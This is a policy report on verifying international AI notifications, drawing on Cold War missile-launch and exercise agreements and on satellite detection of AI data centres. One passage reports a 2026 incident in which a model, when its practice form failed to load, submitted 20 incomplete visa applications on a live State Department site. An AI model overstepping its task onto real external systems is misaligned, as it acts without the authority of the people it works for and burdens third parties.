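# Checking AI notifications against evidence that rivals can gather for themselves

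## What is an AI notification, and what would it mean to check one?

An AI notification is a statement by one government to another that a specified event in the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence will happen, is happening or has happened. The event might be the start of a large computation that produces a new model, or a malfunction that sends an AI system into another country's networks. The idea comes from military practice. Since the Cold War, rival states have told each other about missile launches, exercises and troop movements so that nobody mistakes a routine event for an attack. Diplomats call these notices confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons or technology.

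Checking a notification means comparing it with evidence that does not depend on the sender's word. For military events, much of that evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radar and seismic sensors. It is less obvious what an outsider could look at for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that the other is following the agreed rules, "typically by detecting violations". That definition suits a treaty that sets limits, but a notification may set none, so checking one is the narrower task of finding out whether the statement is true and whether the sender has left anything out.

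### What a notification is for

The simplest use of a notification is to give governments warning. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Haydn Belfield (2025), a researcher at Cambridge, recalled that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. He feared that governments with no warning would scramble to catch up, or overreact. A government that knows when training will end can get its testers, cyber defenders and police ready. Belfield had a company's own government in mind, but a foreign government can use the lead time in the same way, and can also use it to speed up its own programme. Companies already worry that competitors will change their release plans to beat an announced date, and states have at least as much reason to keep such dates secret.

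Notifications also prevent misreading. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an advanced air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to show how hard it can be to separate the machine's contribution to a disaster from the crew's. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by mistake poses the same problem, since to the victim it looks like the work of a state's hackers. A prompt message from the government responsible for the agent might stop a retaliation. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a message will carry more weight if the sender has already disclosed the weakness.

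Notifications also reassure rivals, more through the habit of sending them than through any single notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine, its military kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States, and Washington could at least cite that as a reassuring sign.

Some of these uses depend more on the receiver's trust than others. A warning is useful even if the receiver only half believes it, because preparing often takes little effort. Assurances such as "it was an accident" or "we are running nothing else" are worth little unless the receiver can test them or has other reasons to believe them, because a hostile government would say the same thing.

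### False announcements and omissions

Notification can fail in two ways. One is a false announcement, in which a government gives notice of something that does not happen or is not as described. For example, the computation might never start, or it might be ten times larger than stated. The other is an omission, in which a government does not give notice of a notifiable event.

Suppose government A tells government B that a company will start training a model on 1 March at a named data centre, with a stated amount of computation, and will finish in June. B can watch the site for signatures, the physical, commercial or digital traces that an outsider can detect without the developer's help, and check whether they fit what A said. The evidence may be poor, but B knows where and when to look. If A sends nothing, B must search every building in the country that could hold enough chips, and perhaps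 buildings abroad as well, to find out whether A has left something out. Finding one unreported training run would prove an omission, but B could not prove that there was none, however many searches found nothing.

To find hidden sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and aerial pictures (including infrared), records from companies that supply data-centre components, social media posts and news reports. It pairs the pictures and public reports with inspections of suspect sites. This makes sense because an infrared picture of a warm roof gives a reason to visit a building but doesn't show what the computers inside are doing.

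Even a perfect check on an announced event cannot reveal events that were never announced. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines hardware that would let a data centre produce verifiable records of its computing, and concedes that the method "cannot speak to activities" in data centres without that hardware. It offers a partial solution, which is that if inspectors can match every publicly available model to a recorded training run, a large hidden run becomes unlikely. This inference relies on the assumption that developers publish the models they train.

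A receiver can check whether the figures in a notification are consistent with one another without observing anything. Belfield notes that the length of a training run, the computation it uses, the size of its dataset and the expected ability of the model should be roughly proportional. If a government's figures are not, the receiver has grounds for a question. This would catch careless liars, though a competent one can make the numbers agree. Shoker and colleagues observed in 2023 that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate their models' capabilities as well as to under-report them.

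### From building site to incident

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A notification could cover any of seven kinds of event in the model's lifecycle, which occur in a loose order.

The first stage is **site construction**, in which a company builds a data centre, in effect a warehouse of computers with heavy cooling and a very large electricity supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), written in 2024, projected that the largest training run of 2030 might need a site drawing 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people.

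**Chip delivery** comes next. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Chip models differ so much in speed that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a hall with 50,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inferring electricity use from this unit also requires knowing how much work the chips do per watt. Belfield's 2030 site would hold tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Ten million actual H100s, at roughly 700 watts each, would draw 7 gigawatts before any cooling, so the site could run on his figure of 5 gigawatts only with newer chips that do more work per watt.

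The **training run** is the long computation that produces the model or substantially improves it. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations and its successor GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. He described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard above which regulators would examine a model more closely. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100s a little over three weeks, or 10,000 of them nearly eight months. A notice would therefore need to give the site, the dates and the number of chips, as well as the number of operations, for the receiver to know what to watch for.

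**Testing** overlaps with training and continues after it. The developer, sometimes with a government institute or an outside contractor, probes the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

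**Internal deployment**, which is easy to overlook, is a company's use of a model inside its own organisation, for instance on its own code or research, before or without making it public. American lawmakers have begun to treat this as a separate event. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. The competing MONITOR Act ties its approval requirement to **release**, when outsiders gain access. A rival government can confirm a public release by using the model.

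An **incident** can happen at any time once a model is running, including during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which the American company Anthropic set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but the department did not process any of them.

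Whether that episode would be notifiable depends on the definition. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh would count only a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Twenty unfinished visa forms fall well short of that, so a government bound by this definition would not have to report a similar event on a foreign ministry's website. Participants in the 2023 workshop behind *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* had already noticed the difficulty, and left open which model behaviours would qualify as an incident. Two governments would need to agree on this before either could accuse the other of omitting an incident.

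### Private builders and a product made of software

Missiles belong to governments, so a defence ministry that plans a launch knows the date, site and type, and can send the notice itself. But private companies build most frontier models, and a government can only give notice of what it knows. The State Department learned about the visa applications from Anthropic in October, about five months after the first one. If the form had belonged to another country, Washington could not have told that country any sooner, even with honest intentions.

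Governments are trying to close this gap at home. After the disclosure, a White House task force told AI companies that they must report incidents involving their models, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Elmgren and Koh still judge domestic reporting underdeveloped in both the United States and China, but they would open a channel between the two anyway because waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. That is reasonable, but it makes checking harder, because when a government does not report an event, its rival cannot tell whether the government hid the event or never heard of it.

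The other difference is that a launched missile is a hot physical object whose path sensors can follow, whereas a finished model is a file of numbers. Its developer can copy it, move it or start it up in a different building without changing much that an outsider could see. Shoker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that detection efforts had focused on hardware because software "can easily proliferate and evade monitoring". A year later they added that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

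Belfield is more hopeful because of the hardware involved. He argues that frontier training relies on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure and on a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the controlled dual-use goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He says his case would weaken if better algorithms cut the computation needed, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites.

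The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different events. Construction and chip delivery are entirely physical. Testing and internal deployment mostly involve software and what a company's staff do with it. A training run falls in between, since it is software that ties up a great deal of hardware for weeks or months. Whether outsiders can check an AI notification therefore depends on which event it reports.

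### Who has proposed AI notifications

Later proposals build on ideas similar to those in the early ones. The 2023 workshop, which OpenAI hosted with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, adapted Cold War measures to AI. Its list included crisis hotlines and incident sharing but not advance notice of training runs. The participants did not resolve why states would join an incident-sharing agreement or how anyone could be sure that the reports were accurate. The 2024 article by four of them based its proposal on the exchange of missile-launch data, but states would mainly exchange the results of tests on AI models.

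Belfield's 2025 paper on sharing information before training has the fullest account of what a notice about a training run might contain:

- the expected start and end dates, and the computation in FLOP;
- a description of the training data;
- the expected capability of the model, and how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- the location, ownership, energy source and computing power of the data centres;
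- the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long.

Belfield started from voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and his intended recipients are the public and trusted actors such as a company's home government, not rivals. To turn his list into notifications between states, the home government would have to pass some of it on. Location is the awkward item, because Belfield would keep the full details from the public where they might help an attacker, but a foreign government can check very little without an address. He adds that the largest sites are becoming hard to miss.

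*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further than a confidence-building measure. Its draft would ban the largest training runs, require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above a lower threshold, and have a central body share information about the runs parties declare. The proposals of 2026 are more modest. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel between the United States and China for urgent incidents, and chose the word "notification" because "reporting" sounded like regulation. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren make notification procedures one of four tasks for a standing dialogue, along with shared definitions, routine exchanges and reviews after an incident. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents,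 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

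## How did Cold War rivals check what they told each other?

The AI proposals draw on agreements that the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies made from 1971 on. Most covered missile launches or military exercises large enough to field an invasion force. The table shows what governments had to announce, how early, and what a rival could check the announcement against.

| Agreement | Event to announce | Minimum notice | Independent check |
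|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 (US and USSR) | Missile launch leaving national territory towards the other side; unexplained nuclear incident | None fixed for launches; immediate for incidents | Radar and infrared satellites for launches; seismic sensors for explosions |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 (35 states) | Manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Satellites and radio interception; observers only if invited |
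| Stockholm Document, 1986 (35 states) | Activity with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days; one or two years for the largest | Compulsory observers from 17,000 troops; inspections |
| Launch agreement, 1988 (US and USSR) | Any launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-based ballistic missile | 24 hours | Infrared satellites and radar |
| Vienna Documents, 1990 to 2011 | From 1992, activity with 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Observers from 13,000 troops; inspections; visits to bases |

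### What governments had to announce

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 1971 agreement made some launch notices compulsory. Each superpower promised to give advance notice of any launch that would leave its territory in the direction of the other. Each also promised to report at once any interference with its missile warning systems, and any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Radar could confirm a launch, and seismic sensors could pick up an explosion. But a warhead that broke open without exploding might leave nothing for foreign sensors to detect, so the other side would have had to rely on the report.

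The agreement also missed many Soviet tests, because the missiles landed on Soviet soil. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea filled only part of the gap. It required both navies to warn ships and aircraft away from dangerous areas, but the warnings did not have to identify the hazard, according to the history in the US State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. An area of ocean could therefore be closed for a missile test or for something much more ordinary.

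The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was politically but not legally binding, extended notification to military exercises. In a cable since declassified by the US State Department (2014), American diplomats recalled that the Soviet side had answered a proposal for 60 days' notice with an offer of five. The two sides settled on 21. A notice had to give the general purpose of the exercise, the types and numbers of troops, the area and the dates. Satellites could photograph tank columns and field camps, and listening posts could pick up their radio traffic. Foreign officers on the ground could have counted the forces more reliably, but each state could choose whether to invite any.

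The wording also left room for evasion by either side. The Final Act called for notice of "manoeuvres", but on "movements" it recorded only that the states had studied the question. Unredacted (2014), a blog that draws on declassified records, describes how American advisers considered calling Reforger, a large NATO exercise, "a military movement" to avoid notifying the Soviets. A satellite picture of the tanks would not have shown whether Reforger was a manoeuvre or a movement.

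The same 35 states tightened the rules in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), a product of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). It added an annual calendar of planned exercises and required states to allow observers. A government could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops without at least a year's notice, or one with more than 75,000 without two years' notice. More importantly, a state could no longer refuse an inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported a limit of three inspections a year in any one country, each by a different power. Negotiators had spent many hours making sure that a visiting team would fly exactly where it wanted.

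The Vienna Documents, which European and North American states adopted from 1990 and last revised in 2011, lowered the thresholds again. They added a yearly exchange of data about each state's forces, visits to check that data, and a requirement that a state asked to explain unusual troop activity reply within 48 hours. By then, a government that doubted a notice about an exercise could ask for an explanation, send inspectors, or both.

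### One missile launch, from notice to detection

Missile launches needed far fewer of these procedures. The 1988 agreement has only six short articles, and it covers every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), wherever the missile lands.

Suppose that in 1989 the Soviet Union wants to test-fire an ICBM from Plesetsk, in north-west Russia, to a range on the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east. The missile never leaves Soviet territory, so the 1971 agreement does not apply, but the 1988 agreement does.

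1. At least 24 hours ahead, Moscow sends a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices in the two capitals that exist to exchange such notices. It gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads will land.
2. American officers now know roughly when and where to look. They can alert ships, aircraft and radar crews near Kamchatka.
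3. When the engines ignite, infrared satellites in high orbit detect the heat, usually within about a minute. As the hot exhaust moves across the picture, analysts work out the direction of flight.
4. Radar picks up the missile once it rises above the horizon and measures its path, from which a computer predicts the point of impact. The officers compare this with the coordinates in the notice.

A later plan for a joint Russian–American warning centre shows how much a government can learn from such sensors. According to Alberque and colleagues, each side would have shared the time and area of launch, the general class of missile, the direction of flight, and the time and area of impact. That list covers nearly everything in a 1988 notice and includes details the notice lacks.

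Under the agreement, a government could announce a launch and never carry it out without breaking any rule. A notice remains valid for four days, and the sender does not have to report a cancellation, or a postponement within that time. The sender also decides how large to draw the impact area. For a missile fired from a submarine, the notice need only name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean.

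Failing to announce a launch would be much harder to get away with. The satellites detect missile exhaust whether or not anyone has sent a notice, so an unannounced launch would show up within minutes. With AI, by contrast, omissions are the harder failure to catch.

Even for missiles, the sensors could show that one was heading for the announced area of Kamchatka, but not whether its warhead was live or a dummy. That hardly mattered when the missile would land on Soviet soil, but it would have mattered a great deal if the missile had been heading towards North Dakota. This is one reason why it was worth including the impact area in the notice.

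### The promise not to interfere

All of this depended on each side not interfering with the other's satellites. In May 1972 the two governments signed two arms control agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive ones. Neither gave inspectors access to the other country. Each side would check the other's compliance using its own "national technical means of verification". *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a summary based on State Department material, describes the intensive research into ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

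In Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each side promised to use its technical means of verification, such as satellites, in keeping with international law. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's technical means, which ruled out blinding a satellite with a laser. Finally, each promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, such as building a roof to hide a banned launcher. Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats these promises almost word for word. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting such surveillance and banning interference with it.

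The promise mattered because satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths. A state that knows when one will pass overhead can cover things up or, with more effort, try to disable it. Without Article XII, a government that lost sight of a missile field would not have known whether to blame the weather, a technical fault or an attack. The article made any deliberate interference a violation in itself, whatever it was meant to hide. The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two sides could raise ambiguous activities and unintended interference.

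The ban on concealment did not require either country to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. The ban also protected only the checking of the treaty, so hiding an exercise that a government should have announced under the Helsinki Final Act would not have breached Article XII. It did indirectly help countries check notices about exercises and launches, because satellites used to count missile silos can also photograph troops.

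### Zapad and the trouble with counting soldiers

On 14 August 1981 the Soviet Union gave notice of an exercise called Zapad-81 ("West-81"), which would start on 4 September, exactly 21 days later. The notice named the Baltic Sea and two western military districts. But it left out the number of troops and the types of unit, and Western diplomats who asked the foreign and defence ministries in Moscow for these details did not get them, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981).

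A British minister told the UK Parliament (1982) that, according to the Soviet press, about 100,000 troops seemed to have taken part in the manoeuvre, four times the threshold for notification, and that Moscow had invited no observers. Anyone could see that the Soviet notice was incomplete by comparing it with the list of details in the Final Act, without using a satellite. But the West had no way to make Moscow supply the missing details. Two years later another minister told the UK Parliament (1984) that the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979, and that the Final Act did not absolutely oblige it to invite them.

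Compulsory observers and inspections did not end disputes over troop numbers. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017, just under the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document requires observers. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, put the figure at more than 100,000. Part of the gap arises because a government can count simultaneous drills as separate exercises under separate commanders, each below the threshold, while its neighbours add them together. Outsiders who see a tank regiment leave its barracks cannot tell from that which exercise it officially belongs to.

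An accurate count can also mislead. A CIA study of Warsaw Pact exercises (1983) describes Soyuz-80, which the Soviet General Staff scheduled to begin on 9 December 1980 as cover for sending 15 divisions into Poland. The intervention did not go ahead. If Moscow had sent a notice with the correct date, place and number of divisions, Western satellites could have confirmed all three, and only the stated purpose would have been false.

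### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American spy satellite spotted a new ten-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. This one was deep in the interior, near missile bases.

When the satellite spotted the Soviet radar, construction had already been going on for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Reconnaissance satellites could by then make out objects four inches across, but cloud and the long Arctic night had hidden the building. A pilot flying past would almost certainly have seen it.

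The delay mattered because the treaty's limits on radars were meant to give early warning, and any construction that goes unseen shortens that warning. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, Powell sent President Reagan a 1988 White House paper on the subject. Officials explained in the paper that large radars take years to build, so a ban on putting them in the wrong place gives early warning that a country is preparing a nationwide missile defence.

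Once the Americans had their pictures, they could see where the radar was and which way its antenna faced. But the treaty exempted radars that track objects in space from its limits on large radars, and Moscow said that this was one of them. Applying a rule about location, which a satellite could check, now depended on the radar's function, which a satellite could not check directly.

American analysts used the radar's design to argue against the Soviet explanation. *The Washington Times' Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* draws on a copy of a classified report, which concluded that the radar filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet coverage against incoming missiles and could not track space launches. That left two possible military uses, giving early warning of an attack or guiding interceptors as the "battle manager" of a missile defence.

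American officials and analysts disagreed about the purpose of the Soviet radar in Siberia. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that the Defense Department stressed its possible role in a future nationwide defence. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, told Congress that such radars were large, fixed and easy to attack, so some analysts thought them poorly suited to managing a battle. Twenty senators took the opposite view in a 1988 letter to Reagan, arguing that the inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning time, a loss nobody would accept in a radar meant only for warning.

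Outsiders also checked the radar at Krasnoyarsk. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a picture of it from a Swedish company that sold satellite images, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the picture appeared to confirm the American charge. This was an early case of open-source checking, but it came nearly four years after the secret satellite spotted the radar, and it could confirm only the location. Later that year American visitors toured the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* judged the radar to be the wrong kind for tracking satellites, underpowered and easy to blind.

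Soviet officials already knew what the radar was for. Katayev (1986), a Communist Party arms control official, wrote in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards across Soviet territory, to cover a missile threat from the north-east. He also noted that his government had given the Americans "numerous explanations" involving space. His account fits early warning much better than battle management, and it suggests that the senators read too much into the inland site. An American official had already told the Los Angeles Times that a legal site on the periphery would have been somewhat more expensive, which is probably a better explanation for the choice of site.

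Moscow kept up the story for nearly three more years. In July 1988 its chief arms control expert still said that the radar tracked "space objects", but he offered to dismantle it if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then proposed turning the radar into an international space centre. In October 1989 Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

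The pictures established where the radar was and which way it faced. The treaty had a rule about both, so the pictures were enough to support a charge of violation. They did not establish what the radar was for, and the experts who studied it most closely still disagreed after years of looking. A rival looking at a data centre has less to go on, because no treaty specifies where the building may stand or what shape it must have.

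### How much did observation contribute?

Cold War notification of missile launches worked at least partly because each side could detect the other's launches for itself. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it came into force, and a state that skipped a notice would have expected the other to see the launch anyway. But the agreement would have the same record if neither side had any reason to skip a notice. A government testing a missile gains nothing if its rival mistakes the test for an attack, and the mistake could provoke a devastating attack in response.

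An incident in 1995 shows the limits of observation by itself. Russian officers detected a Norwegian research rocket and mistook it for an American missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The sensors worked, but the officers needed the notice to make sense of what they saw.

Observation also could not keep a country announcing its launches when it felt that its rival was not reciprocating. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement of 2002, asks its members to announce missile and space launches. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own notices in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. American satellites could see Russian launches throughout these years.

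India and Pakistan made similar agreements with weaker sensors, since neither had a network of early-warning satellites like those of the superpowers. In 2005 they agreed to announce ballistic missile tests at least 72 hours before a five-day launch window. Each has complained that the other failed to announce some tests, and Alberque and colleagues call compliance spotty, based partly on interviews with officials in both capitals. Yet the agreement has survived, and so has a yearly exchange of lists of nuclear facilities that began in 1992. Fear of war seems to be enough to sustain such arrangements, but full compliance may require better observation.

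The most ambitious attempt to combine notification with observation failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. The project stalled over missile defence, funding, legal liability and taxes, and the center never opened, while the simpler 1988 agreement remained in effect. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than intrusive ones. This case supports their conclusion, although the dispute over missile defence might have stopped a modest scheme as well.

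Access on the ground was the decisive improvement in checking military exercises. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the effect was to make any massing of forces subject to "prompt accountability and mandatory onsite inspection". An inspector can talk to officers, look inside vehicles and count soldiers in a camp, none of which a satellite can do. But inspectors can be certain of conditions only while they are present, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in its report on Krasnoyarsk.

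The pictures gave the United States a case to press, but it still needed bargaining power to end the violation. The Americans knew about the radar for six years before Moscow admitted what it was. By then Washington had made dismantling the radar a condition for any new treaty on strategic weapons, and the Soviet leadership had come to want such a treaty more than it wanted the radar.

Rivals could rely on observation to check launch notifications, because one kind of sensor could detect nearly every launch that mattered. Observation was less useful for checking notifications of exercises, and it could be almost no help with the accidents covered by the 1971 agreement. Fear of nuclear war sustained all three kinds of notification. AI notification cannot simply rely on a similar fear, because governments do not yet agree on how dangerous an unannounced training run would be.

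### What remains after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required far more notifications than the agreements above. Each side had to tell the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a missile, launcher or bomber, and the two exchanged more than 25,000 notifications after the treaty took effect in 2011. The method came from the first START treaty of 1991. The US State Department's *Notification Protocol* for that treaty required the date and location of each change and, for mobile missiles, each missile's unique identifier. Satellites could help check the totals but could not read these identifiers. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base, read the identifier on a missile and compare it with the notifications.

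Russia stopped implementing New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia and the United States then had no bilateral limit on offensive strategic arms for the first time in decades, apart from a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue on a replacement (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear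 risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

The older notification agreements do not depend on New START. The 1988 launch agreement has no end date, and either side must give 12 months' notice to leave it. A 1989 agreement, also still in force, requires each side to announce one major exercise with heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead. Russia says that it kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START. In November 2024, it warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and Washington knew from the warning that it was not the target of the attack.

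It is harder to establish whether both sides have kept to the 1988 agreement since February 2026. The notices are confidential, and Alberque and colleagues infer compliance because neither government has accused the other of a breach. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because a government might raise a missing notice in private or ignore it. The surveillance used to check the notices has also lost some legal protection, because New START's own promise not to interfere with national technical means ended with the treaty.

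China, the country that matters most for AI notifications, has never fully joined this system. It has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement but has resisted a formal agreement with the United States, citing operational security and concerns about intelligence gathering. But in 2024 it notified Washington and other governments before firing an ICBM into the Pacific. That notice revealed very little, because American sensors would almost certainly have detected the missile anyway.

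## What does an AI data centre show to an outsider?

An AI data centre is less conspicuous than a missile's exhaust, but it stays in one place, takes a year or more to build and gives off an enormous amount of heat. Nearly all the electricity its computers use becomes heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, where commercial satellites can photograph it. The images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a government without spy satellites can buy much of the evidence. So can open-source analysts, researchers outside government intelligence who work from public records, commercial satellite images and company statements.

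Much of the published work comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a public database of large AI data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to read the satellite images.

### From bare ground to running machines

The Federation divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when the owner brings the systems into service. The resolution of an image, meaning the width of ground each pixel covers, determines which of these stages an analyst can see.

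The early stages of construction can be seen in images with little detail. Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free, has pixels 10 metres across, which is enough to show bare earth, a new road or a large roof. Sharper images are useful before the roof covers the foundations, because an analyst may be able to work out from the foundations how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

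Commissioning is the hardest stage to put a date on, because the outside of the building barely changes. Analysts look for cranes leaving, cars in the car park and signs that the cooling equipment is running.

The Federation puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. For the biggest American sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years between starting construction and reaching a capacity of 1 gigawatt. The one-year figure was a projection by the American company xAI for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee.

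Pictures are less useful for finding a site, because a large hall can look too ordinary to stand out. Epoch AI normally starts from a news report, a company announcement or an existing database. For example, its analysts read in the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

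### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

A finished data hall and a warehouse are both large boxes with flat, pale roofs, but an analyst can tell them apart by the equipment outside. If the analyst sees only trucks and loading areas around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Bare earth, new roads, large roofs | 10 m |
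| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm |
| Substation, which changes the voltage of grid power | Open grey lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm |
| Gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | Rows of large units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm |
| Backup generators, usually diesel | Rows of thin boxes without fans, close to the hall | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water | Rectangular blocks with a few large fans | 50 cm |
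| Air-cooled chillers, which are large refrigeration units | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or better to count the fans |

Cooling equipment, generators or a substation alone can mislead, because factories have substations and hospitals have backup generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore looks for all three together.

Cooling is the most revealing of the three, because a data centre needs so much of it for its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that a site drawing 10 megawatts (MW) fits into about 2,000 square metres but still needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with an array of towers is therefore unusual enough to be worth checking. In one test, an image classifier identified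 every sampled data centre above 10 MW.

This method doesn't work on some designs. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Builders in China and the Gulf also often put substations indoors, out of sight, and many sites get their power from a plant miles away.

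### Seeing the heat

An ordinary satellite picture records reflected sunlight, so it shows equipment but not whether it is on. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. Those pixels are too coarse to count the fans on a chiller, but the Federation expects the satellite to show useful detail of buildings and other infrastructure.

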